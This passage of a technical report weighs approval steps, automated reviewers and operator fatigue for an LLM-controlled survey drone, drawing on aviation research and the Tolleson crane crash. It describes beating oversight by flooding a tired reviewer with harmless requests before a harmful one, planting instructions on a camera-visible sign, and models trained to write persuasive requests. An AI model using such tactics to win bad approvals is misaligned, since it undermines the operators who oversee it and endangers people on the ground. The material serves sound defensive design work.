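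Air traffic control is an encouraging exception. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined alerts that two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or answered them later. Controllers watch the traffic themselves and often act before the alert sounds. An operator who stands beside the car park and follows the whole flight is in a similar position, unlike a remote operator who looks at the site only when a request appears.

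### When a warning replaces a barrier

DJI's drones provide a test of what happens when software warns pilots instead of stopping them. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 its apps in the United States would treat the former no-fly zones around places such as airports and prisons as "Enhanced Warning Zones", where pilots get an alert but can continue. It had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries in January 2024. According to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, DJI had imposed the US no-fly zones voluntarily, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires only that pilots receive a warning.

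Earlier evidence suggests that warnings alone do little to deter pilots. AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports* describes a study that tracked 192 flights by 73 DJI drones near Daytona Beach airport over 13 days in 2018. Zones that only displayed a warning, or that pilots could easily override, did not seem to deter flights significantly. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, reached the same conclusion from another sample of flights. Neither study assigned zones at random, and pilots may have had other reasons to avoid the places where DJI enforced its limits.

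The effect of the 2025 change is harder to establish. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a report for the FAA, predicts more flights into protected areas, but its data come from before the change. Comparing flights before and after the change would also be difficult. While DJI still enforced its zones, the researchers could match only 121 of 376 flights detected near Terre Haute airport in Indiana to an automated airspace authorisation, and some of the other pilots may have had a different kind of permission.

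A tool server should keep refusing commands that break flight limits, rather than asking the operator to approve them. The warehouse fence now makes it impossible for the drone to leave the site. If the operator could approve flights outside the fence, a tired operator could let the drone leave.

### How many requests a person can handle

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, gives a simple model of how requests wear a reviewer down. After *n* requests, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

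*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Here *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review without making mistakes. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 10, the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous action at the twentieth request and a 40% chance at the fortieth.

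Turan combined this with an automated guard that scores 125 actions by a coding agent and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer. If the guard sends too few, it lets dangerous actions through. If it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous actions. For a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer had to check every action.

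This optimum follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not fit the formula to real people. The formula assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous command at first, but Anthropic's testers caught about 17%. The formula is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how many dangerous commands an operator will catch.

Turan's simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by burying one harmful action among many harmless ones. A guard that requested approval for 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that requested approval for only 26% still stopped every attack after 50, but began to fail after about 100. Someone who can plant text in a drone's instructions might try the same thing by making the language model propose dozens of pointless detours before the harmful command.

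### Approving the plan instead of each step

*SAUCF* (Shah, Aggarwal and Saraswat, 2025) describes a farmland survey system that uses plan approval. The farmer asks aloud for a survey, and GPT-4 turns the request into settings such as the field boundary and height. If the field is larger than 4 hectares, the system warns that the flight may be long and asks for confirmation. Ordinary planning software then calculates the waypoints and draws them on a satellite map. The operator can adjust, reject or approve the plan, and confirms once more before the motors start.

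Planning took 72.8 seconds on average, and verifying the operator's voice and face took about 32 seconds more. For a flight of 20 or 30 minutes, that is a short wait to avoid stopping at every waypoint. Approving a map does little good unless the drone follows it, and in test flights at five heights, the drone stayed close to the plan. At the worst height, its average distance from the planned waypoints was 0.52 m.

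SAUCF also has a filter that sorts spoken commands into safe and unsafe before planning begins. It classified 39 of 40 test commands correctly and wrongly accepted one unsafe command. Shah and colleagues did not test whether operators notice a bad plan, so their results are better evidence that plan approval is convenient than that it is safe. The best evidence that people look at plans is still that Claude Code users send back 39% of them.

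Plan approval can fail because one bad leg is easy to miss among forty good ones. The server can help by marking the legs that pass near the crane, leave the site or cross places where people walk. It still has to ask about moving hazards. People may also prefer some checks during the flight. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmation during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

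If the effects of an action are reversible, the operator can also review them in one batch afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and prompts the user during the work only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. A drone's flight over a crowd can't be undone, but the drone can keep its pictures on board until the operator chooses which to upload.

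### Standing permissions

A standing permission reduces requests by approving commands in advance, but the easiest permissions to write tend to be too broad. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Almost all of these users had rules that allowed any command, or allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. The drone equivalent is the "Always" option in the warehouse chat request. Claude Code ignores such broad rules when it switches to automated review, and a tool server could refuse to accept them.

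A safer permission specifies a place, a height range, an aircraft and an end time. For example, the operator might allow the drone to fly above the roof at heights between 15 and 40 m until 17:00, as long as it stays at least 20 m from the crane. Before the operator accepts a permission, the screen should show a map of every flight it would allow.

Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a person's earlier decisions. This could save many requests, but an operator who has approved ten crossings without looking has shown that they are tired, not that they consider the crossing safe. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. The server should therefore never create a permission just because the operator keeps approving, especially during a flight.

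Rules that forbid something are easier to trust, because they still work when the operator is tired. But people may not choose them, even when they don't interfere with the task. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked two extra actions and no required ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. The designer should forbid commands that the job never needs, such as following a person, instead of leaving that choice to the operator.

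### Automated review

A second model can check each command and pass only the doubtful ones to the operator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes its version. Commands that can't do much harm run immediately. For the rest, the model first makes a quick decision that favours blocking. If it decides to block a command, it reasons through the case more carefully and makes the final decision.

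The reviewer receives the user's request and the agent's proposed commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it with a confident but false account of what the user wants. It also doesn't receive the web pages or files the agent has read, which makes it harder for an attacker's text to reach the reviewer.

The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless commands in a sample of 10,000 from real work, and adding the careful second look reduced this to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

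These results don't transfer directly to flight. In coding, the user's words and the command often contain enough information to recognise the danger, but a reviewer of flight commands needs a map and a current picture, as the operator does. Lu and colleagues' household tests showed that models are worse at judging hazards from pictures, so their safety judgement over a car park could be well below 89%. An attacker could also write instructions to the model on a sign that the camera sees.

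When the reviewer is confident that a command is dangerous, the server should refuse it and let the model find another way, as Claude Code does. Yan's participants approved almost half of the extra actions that the model had passed to them, so asking the operator instead can undo a correct judgement. The server should ask only when the operator may know more, for example when a figure in the picture could be a person or a post.

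"Doubtful" also has no fixed meaning. Turan gave the same 125 actions to three simulated reviewers, language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict. The pragmatic one classified 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45. A drone designer would face the same problem when deciding how near a person has to be before the server requests approval.

The main weakness is that the operator never sees commands that the reviewer wrongly approves. Anthropic recommends that people still check high-stakes changes to live systems. A flight over people is also high-stakes, so the server should always ask the operator before one, even if the reviewer approves it.

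### Models that ask when they are uncertain

Another approach is to let the model that flies the drone ask for help when it is unsure. The best-known early example is KnowNo, a robot planner that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the table. The model lists the possible actions and scores each one, and the planner keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot does it, and if several do, it asks the person to choose.

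The researchers set the threshold using example tasks whose right answers they knew. They could then guarantee, for instance, that the remaining actions would include a correct one in at least 85% of new tasks. The guarantee holds only if the new tasks resemble the examples, so a threshold set using surveys of empty roofs may not be reliable for a car park at the end of a shift.

More recent systems adjust to the user. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, by Shukla and colleagues, which uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when a coding agent should ask. This should reduce needless questions, but Hedwig could also learn from a tired user's approvals to stop asking about something dangerous.

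For a drone, the bigger problem is that a model's uncertainty does not measure danger. The model may be sure which corner of the car park the operator means and fly there without asking, even though people are standing there. It may also ask which of two harmless viewpoints the operator prefers. Alt's robot-arm tests found both faults. Questions from the model are useful for finding out what the operator wants, but they should not replace the triggers in the tool server or count towards any limit on safety requests.

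### A cap on requests per hour

A cap on requests forces the designer to reserve them for the commands that matter most. The evidence does not support a particular number. Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, but they did badly from the start, and Turan chose capacities of 10, 25 and 50 for the simulation without measuring anyone. A designer might start with ten requests per hour of flight and treat every flight that reaches the cap as a sign that a trigger is too sensitive or the plan too vague.

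How the server handles commands after the tenth request matters more than the exact limit. It must refuse them, because if they ran without approval, an attacker could use up the allowance with harmless requests and then send the dangerous one. Refusing can end a survey early, but it can't expose anyone to an unchecked command. The drone can still land, hold position or return.

Under a related rule, Claude Code stops relying on automated review after that review blocks three commands in a row or twenty in a session, and goes back to asking the user about individual commands. This is reasonable for someone at a desk, but a drone operator would get a burst of requests just when the model is behaving strangely, so the drone should return instead.

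### One survey with 40 requests or 3

Suppose the warehouse survey consists of a launch, 27 moves above the roof and 12 passes over the car park. A server that requires approval for every command sends 40 requests. Alternatively, the operator can approve the plan, then the launch, then the start of the car park pictures, which the drone takes before the site opens. The server sends another request only if something unexpected happens.

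The table gives two estimates of the catch rate. The first assumes a straight-line fall from 17% at the first request to 5% after 50, in line with Anthropic's figures. The second uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 10. The hovering time assumes an attentive operator, who takes 8 seconds to answer.

| | 40 requests | 3 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the air | 39 | 1 |
| Time spent hovering for answers | 5 min 12 s | 8 s |
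| Average catch rate, from Anthropic's figures | 12% | 17% |
| Catch rate at the last request, from Anthropic's figures | 8% | 17% |
| Average catch rate, from Turan's formula | 77% | 100% |

The two estimates differ on how good operators are, but they are fairly similar on the effect of asking less often. In both, the average catch rate with 40 requests is about three-quarters of the rate with 3. The shorter list therefore protects people better only if it includes more than about three-quarters of the dangerous commands on the longer list.

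The three requests here are well chosen. The plan shows the crane, the launch request comes when someone may be standing near the propellers, and the last request comes just before the drone flies over the place where people are most likely to be. If the model later proposes a low pass that isn't in the plan, the server sends a fourth request that gives the reason for the interruption. If the server sent 40 requests, the one for that pass might be the 33rd and would look much like the 32 before it.

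Under the shorter list, no scheduled request will prompt anyone to check the roof again if a worker climbs onto it after the operator has approved the plan. With 40 requests, the operator would have had up to 27 chances to notice the worker, though perhaps without looking carefully at most of those requests. The designer can remove much of this risk by locking the roof hatch during the flight and having the drone stop automatically if its camera detects a person.

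## Why an attentive operator may still approve a bad command

An operator who gets three requests in a flight should be fresh for each of them, but may still approve a dangerous command, even on the first request. People tend to accept a machine's proposal without checking it against other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. Alert fatigue builds up as harmless requests accumulate, but automation bias can affect the first request as much as the hundredth. In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Asking less often can therefore reduce alert fatigue without removing automation bias.

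### Omission, commission and missing information

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong proposal even though evidence against it is available.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, although their instruments showed the correct information and they knew the instruments were reliable. Students have less to lose than pilots, so these percentages may not apply to drone operators.

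Some bad approvals happen because the operator had nothing to check the proposal against, not because of bias. The two problems need different remedies.

| What happens at the warehouse | Type of error | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A worker climbs onto the roof in plain view, but no request appears and the operator does not stop the drone | Omission | Automatic stop, and a duty to watch the flight |
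| The live picture shows forty people, and the operator approves the crossing | Commission | A request that makes the operator look before answering |
| People are waiting behind a door that the camera cannot see, and a remote operator approves | Missing information | A wider view or someone on site |

An approval step can itself make operators more likely to miss hazards. Once the server asks about some hazards, the operator may assume there is no danger when it doesn't ask. Similarly, if the detector draws boxes around two people in a picture, the operator may look only at the boxes and miss a third person.

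In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a driving system that drivers are supposed to supervise. The board's recommendations included better monitoring of whether drivers are paying attention.

Operators can make commission errors even when they look at the evidence. The experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* suggest that some people check too little of the evidence, some see contradictory evidence and discount it, and some look at it without taking it in. A log showing that the operator opened the camera picture would rule out only the possibility that they never looked.

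### What pilots missed when a machine asked for consent

The closest experiment to a drone approval step took place in an airliner simulator. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation proceed. Pilots often missed the conflict and so allowed the action, especially under time pressure.

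*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two forms the conflicts took. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It might break a rule, or tell the pilot to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable but the automation carries it out badly, by doing less than the pilot expects, more, or something different.

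Pilots were worst at noticing implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the height restrictions for the descent (Olson, 2001, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*). Pilots tend to check whether the system has done what they asked, so they often don't look for changes they didn't request.

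A language model can easily propose a command that does what the operator asked but also makes changes they did not ask for. Suppose the operator asks for a closer picture of the gate, and the model proposes one call that moves the drone to the gate, lowers it to 15 m and turns the camera towards the neighbour's windows. An operator who checks only that the drone is going to the gate may approve the call. The approval request should therefore list every change from the drone's current state, starting with those the operator did not ask for.

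Even an operator who is told where to look may miss an error. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with evidence of an error still missed the error. The page was full of similar-looking numbers, much like a request that shows only coordinates.

Telling operators to trust the machine less may not be enough. In the dissertation *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots missed more conflicts when they trusted air traffic control highly, but also when they had little trust in the automation. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the computer concentrated on whether it was obeying the controller and did not question the controller's instruction. A drone operator might similarly check that the model has obeyed their own instruction without asking whether the instruction was sensible.

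Time pressure makes a bad command harder to catch. Olson reviews research that found hurried people use less information and stick to one strategy. The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, is an example. The crew had accepted a late change of approach and meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo. They entered "R", which the flight computer matched to another beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. The computer had carried out a valid command to fly to a real place, as a drone would if the language model chose the wrong one of two car parks.

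The pilots in the experiment were professionals flying a familiar type of aircraft, so inexperience doesn't explain what they missed. They may even have noticed a larger share of conflicts than they would in ordinary service, where conflicts are rare and pilots have less reason to look for them, because every descent in the experiment contained one. However, the Boeing 757 entered service in 1983, and its automation gave pilots poor feedback about what it was going to do. A drone request with a map and a live picture should give the operator better feedback, provided the danger appears on one of them.

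The approve button can also change people's sense of responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that an interface can put psychological distance between people and the harm they authorise, especially if they see the interface as a legitimate authority. A green tick beside "all flight checks passed" could have this effect. The server has only compared the command with the fence and the ceiling, but the operator may take the tick to mean that the flight is safe. The wording "inside the fence; nobody has checked for people" would show more clearly what the operator still has to do.

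### Whether experience and training help

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice or training does not eliminate it. The review also finds that complacency, a related problem in which a person monitors a machine too little, arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention. An operator who is also talking to site staff and watching the battery is therefore at risk, even if they fly well.

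Experience with AI, as distinct from experience with the task, may affect how much an operator trusts a model's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. The participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about licensed operators. But it suggests that a short demonstration in which the model does everything right is a bad introduction, because it could give new operators just enough experience to trust the model too much.

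Training should therefore include bad proposals. In the experiments on automated aids, seeing the aid fail affected people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice did. An instructor could have the simulated model propose a crossing while people walk into view, then show the trainee what they approved. This should teach operators which mistakes to expect, though Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to think they would then catch every one.

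Long use may also weaken the skills needed to check commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising them, because they get less practice at the task and have less reason to think critically. It cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and became mentally distant from the code they had to review.

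This is a position paper that reports no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from fields such as writing and programming, but the argument is plausible for drones. An operator who hasn't flown by hand for a year is probably worse at judging whether a drone can stop before the crane, and would certainly be slower to take over. Regular manual flights would maintain both skills. They would take some staff time but wouldn't delay the survey.

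Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make the model better at obtaining bad approvals. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If they count every approval as a success, training rewards the wording that persuaded a tired operator, and the next model may write more persuasive requests for commands that are no safer. Developers should therefore not train models on approval logs from drone flights unless someone has independently checked whether the approved flights were safe.

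### When the model explains its command

A language model can give a fluent reason for almost any command. For example, "I will descend to 15 m to get sharper images of the parking bays" is true whether the car park is empty or full, so this reason doesn't help the operator decide whether the drone should descend.

Experiments on other kinds of advice suggest that explanations often just make people agree more. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an explanation can act as an anchor, a first opinion that people adjust too little.

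Explanations can help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze with a simulated AI. People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation made spotting an error much easier than solving the maze alone. For example, someone can see that an arrow through a wall is a mistake without first finding the right route.

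A talk hosted by NASA is more optimistic about transparency. It argues that more automation brings greater benefits when the machine is right and greater problems when it is wrong, and that showing people what the machine is doing reduces the problems while keeping the benefits. This fits the maze result if transparency means showing evidence, such as the predicted path on a map, but less well if it means showing the model's written justification for its choice.

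A useful explanation of a drone command makes a claim the operator can quickly check. "The nearest person is 42 m from the path, beside the white van" points to a place in the picture, and if someone is standing closer, the operator can see that the claim is wrong. "The area is clear and the risk is low" gives the operator nothing specific to check. None of these experiments involved drones, so a designer should test a few explanations with real operators before adding them to every request.

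The model's text may also contain a warning, as it often did in Alt's robot-arm tests. The server could extract such warnings and display them prominently, while hiding the model's arguments for the command until the operator has looked at the picture. This would bias the operator towards refusal, which is reasonable over a car park, where a needless refusal loses only a few minutes of survey time.

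### When the picture can't contradict the proposal

An operator can catch a mistake only if some of the evidence is independent of it. *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (DroneXL, 2025) reports that two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed during tests in Oregon in December 2024. Their laser height sensors registered rain as the ground, and the drones shut down their propellers more than 60 m up. If such a drone had first shown an operator the prompt "Landed, height 0 m. Stop the motors?", the height would have come from the same faulty sensor and so would have agreed with the proposal. A camera picture or a satellite-based height would have shown the error.

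A narrow camera view causes a similar problem. A camera with a field of view *θ* that points straight down from height *h* covers a strip of ground with width

*w* = 2*h* tan(*θ*/2).

From a height of 15 m, a camera with an 80-degree view covers about 25 m of ground, less than half of the 60 m crossing. A person just outside the picture is about 13 m from its centre and can walk to the centre in 9 seconds, roughly as long as an attentive operator takes to answer. The operator could therefore see an accurate picture of empty tarmac, approve the command, and still send the drone over someone.

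At 50 m, the same camera covers 84 m, enough for the whole crossing. But in video 1,280 pixels wide, a person half a metre across is only about 8 pixels wide, compared with 25 at 15 m. The operator may need the wide picture to see who could enter the path and a closer one to tell a person from a post. Taking both before the drone descends would add a few seconds.

The operator also loses independence from the model if the model chooses where to point the camera. A model that has overlooked the staff entrance is unlikely to photograph it. The tool server should use a fixed rule to aim the camera based on the predicted path, so that the model's mistake does not also determine what the operator sees.

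A delayed picture has the same weakness. If the operator sees the same image the model used to choose its command, the operator may agree with the command only because that image is out of date. Frozen video is particularly misleading over a quiet car park, where a live picture may also stay unchanged for several seconds. A running clock in the image lets the operator tell frozen video from live video.

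### The Tolleson crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was injured, and no language model was involved. Amazon's planning software sets each path before take-off, according to the FAA's *Biological Resources and Agency Consultation*, which covers the MK30 at another site. The accident is relevant because the drones followed a permitted route into a danger that no geofence or altitude ceiling would have excluded.

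NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes investigation records, carries the NTSB's factual accounts of both collisions.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 2 km from the launch point |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs |
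| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 46 m from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends about 49 m beyond the crane |

The planned flight height was about 61 m, and the crane's operator estimated that the boom reached about 60 m. Someone who saw both figures would have refused the flight. But Amazon's crews scanned for obstructions only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, and the crane went up between scans.

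The people responsible for the first flight probably lacked the information to refuse it, so this part of the accident is not good evidence of automation bias. If an approval request had cited the 06:58 scan, a careful operator would have had little reason to object. The crane had arrived before the scan but was not yet standing, so a crew looking for obstructions could correctly find none. They would have had a reason to ask about the crane if they had also been looking for anything that might go up that day.

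The NTSB's accounts do not establish what was on the remote pilots' screens at Tolleson or whether anyone tried to stop either drone. At Amazon's Texas site, which used an earlier drone, the operator in command sat in a control room behind the launch pad, according to the company. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* describes remote pilots who oversee the aircraft while an onboard system does most of the obstacle avoidance.

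A pilot watching a forward camera would have had little time anyway. The first drone flew for 99 seconds after it departed. At the MK30's typical speed of about 30 m/s, a pilot who noticed the crane's boom from 300 m away would have had 10 seconds to recognise it and act. The onboard system might have reacted faster, but it did not prevent either collision. According to Aviation Today, Amazon had told regulators that the system on its earlier MK27 would detect obstructions as well as aircraft. A pilot given that assurance might reasonably have relied on the system to avoid cranes.

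The second flight is harder to excuse. It departed more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped, so there was evidence that something had gone wrong and enough time for a person to decide. NTSB Reports describes a similar route for the second drone, north from the launch point and then east. If a member of staff saw that the first drone had disappeared and let the second launch, automation bias is one possible explanation. But the NTSB's accounts do not establish whether the staff knew about the disappearance or whether the launch needed anyone's approval.

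A tool server could prevent the second collision without relying on anybody's judgement. If a drone is lost for an unknown reason, the server should refuse every launch on the same route until someone has found out why.

Amazon resumed flights within days and, according to DroneXL, added visual inspections for cranes. More frequent scans should help, but a crane can still go up between them. With scans five hours apart, a crane raised at a random time goes undetected for two and a half hours on average. Hourly scans would cut this to half an hour, during which a busy launch site could still send out many drones. Builders along the route could instead tell the drone company before they raise a crane.

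### Making the operator look first

Designers can change the approval request so that the operator has to look at the evidence before responding to the proposal. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people using a simulated AI system. In one, people made their own decision before they saw the system's recommendation. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, so an operator's complaint about an extra step is not reason enough to remove it.

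At the warehouse, the server could show the live picture for three seconds before revealing the command. The operator would then see the car park without already having "fly across at 15 m" in mind. This is probably the easiest change to make, but the operator may not look at the picture for the full three seconds.

A question about what is below the drone is harder to answer without looking than a request for approval. The screen might offer "people", "vehicles only", "nobody" and "can't tell". The server would refuse the crossing if the operator chose "people" or "can't tell". It would also refuse if they chose "nobody" but the detector had found people, and would show them the disagreement. The detector's boxes should appear only after the operator answers, so that the operator can't copy them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar questions and commitments, but don't measure how well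 they work. No experiment covered in this report shows how many more dangerous commands the question would catch, and some operators would probably press "nobody" out of habit after a dozen crossings.

A second reviewer sounds like the strongest safeguard. If each of two people catches 60% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. But suppose 30% of the dangers are outside the picture that both people see. Each must then catch six-sevenths of the visible dangers to reach 60% overall, and together they catch

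0.7 × (1 − (1/7)²) ≈ 69%.

Adding a second approver loses most of its expected benefit because the two people share a blind spot. Parasuraman and Manzey's review finds that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and the second person may also check less carefully after seeing that a colleague has approved. Each should therefore decide without seeing the other's answer, and either should be able to reject the command.

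The next table shows how these measures affect the 16-second limit for the crossing. It uses the earlier model of attentive pilots, and assumes that naming what is below takes four seconds and that the second reviewer is as quick as the first.

| Design | Average time to approve | Approvals that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 8 s | 9% |
| Picture alone for 3 seconds first | 11 s | 17% |
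| Operator names what is below | 12 s | 20% |
| Two reviewers at the same time | 11 s | 18% |
| Two reviewers, one after the other | 16 s | 43% |

The extra time uses little battery if there are few requests, but it at least doubles the share of missed deadlines. If the server gives early notice of the crossing, the operator can name what is below while the drone is still flying to the edge of the roof, and then only has to check the current picture when the command appears. Two reviewers in sequence are too slow for the crossing but suit plan approval, where a few more seconds make no difference.

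A second reviewer is most useful if they have different evidence and less interest in finishing the job. For example, a site manager at the staff entrance can see people the camera misses and has no survey to complete. A colleague looking at the same screen as the operator adds much less. At Tolleson, the crane operator felt the first impact at 09:49 and was still examining the damage when the second drone hit. If they had had a phone number for Amazon's control room, they might have stopped the second drone before it took off.

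## How many drones one person can approve for

The company that surveys the warehouse may have nineteen other sites, and it will probably want one operator to answer requests from all twenty. An operator can judge only one request at a time, so each added drone makes the others wait longer. Arithmetic gives a rough upper limit on the size of the fleet. That limit holds only if the operator checks the twentieth drone as carefully as the first, which the evidence on alert fatigue makes doubtful.

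### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time, *NT*, is how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction effort, *IE*, is roughly the time a person needs to get it working well again. The fan-out is then

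*FO* = (*NT* + *IE*)/*IE* = *NT*/*IE* + 1.

While one robot works alone, the operator has time to help *NT*/*IE* others, and the added 1 counts the first robot itself.

With an approval step, neglect time is the gap between one answer and the same drone's next request. The short version of the warehouse survey has three requests in a half-hour flight, or one every 600 seconds. If each answer takes 20 seconds, the neglect time is 580 seconds and the fan-out is 600 divided by 20, or 30.

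The 20-second figure is an assumption. The attentive remote pilots described earlier averaged 8 seconds, which would give a fan-out of 75. The busy ones averaged up to 42 seconds, which would reduce it to 14. An operator with many sites also has to work out which one is on the screen, so a designer should plan for well over 8 seconds.

The longer version of the survey, in which the operator approves every command, produces 40 requests in half an hour. If each request takes 20 seconds, one drone would take up 1,600 seconds of the operator's time per hour, and the fan-out would be just over two drones per operator.

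A high fan-out can be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down. A drone that flies at half speed might send half as many requests per hour, so the operator could handle twice as many drones without photographing any more roofs. Olsen and Goodrich also expect interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, because the operator has more to remember about each one.

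### Time lost to waiting

The basic formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the average wait, *WT*:

*FO* = *NT*/(*IE* + *WT*) + 1.

Adding a 40-second wait before each 20-second answer would cut the warehouse estimate from 30 drones to about 11. This correction is crude because the operator may be doing useful work for another drone during the wait. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit on how many aircraft a person can control, not as a prediction.

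In a test of this idea, 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated military aircraft in two half-hour sessions. The software's help ranged from showing the schedule as a table of text to arming and firing the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Including the waits lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, and the reduction was 36% even with the veto window. Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are weak evidence.

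Queues caused little of the waiting, averaging 35 seconds, compared with 264 seconds lost because the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Some participants forgot an aircraft and left it circling, or let one fly into a threat area. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed attention.

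An approval step should prevent some of these lapses, because the server alerts the operator to each command it is holding. But it can't alert the operator to a hazard that no trigger has detected. If a worker climbs onto the roof, an operator with one drone might notice unprompted, but an operator with twenty will probably be looking at another site.

### Requests as a queue

Fan-out gives the fleet size at which the operator has no time left, but waits become long before that. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, use the simplest standard queue, in which one person deals with tasks that arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. If answers take *s* seconds on average and fill a share *ρ* of the operator's time, the average wait before an answer begins is

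*W* = *sρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

With six requests per drone per hour and 20 seconds for each answer, *ρ* is the number of drones divided by 30.

| Drones | Operator's time filled | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait if a waiting drone sends no more requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 4 s | 3 s |
| 10 | 33% | 10 s | 8 s |
| 15 | 50% | 20 s | 15 s |
| 20 | 67% | 40 s | 27 s |
| 27 | 90% | 180 s | 57 s |
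| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | 78 s |

The simple formula overestimates waits for large fleets. It assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many drones are already waiting, but a drone that hovers until it gets an answer can't send another request. The last column accounts for this, and its waits are shorter because the drones are getting less work done and so send fewer requests.

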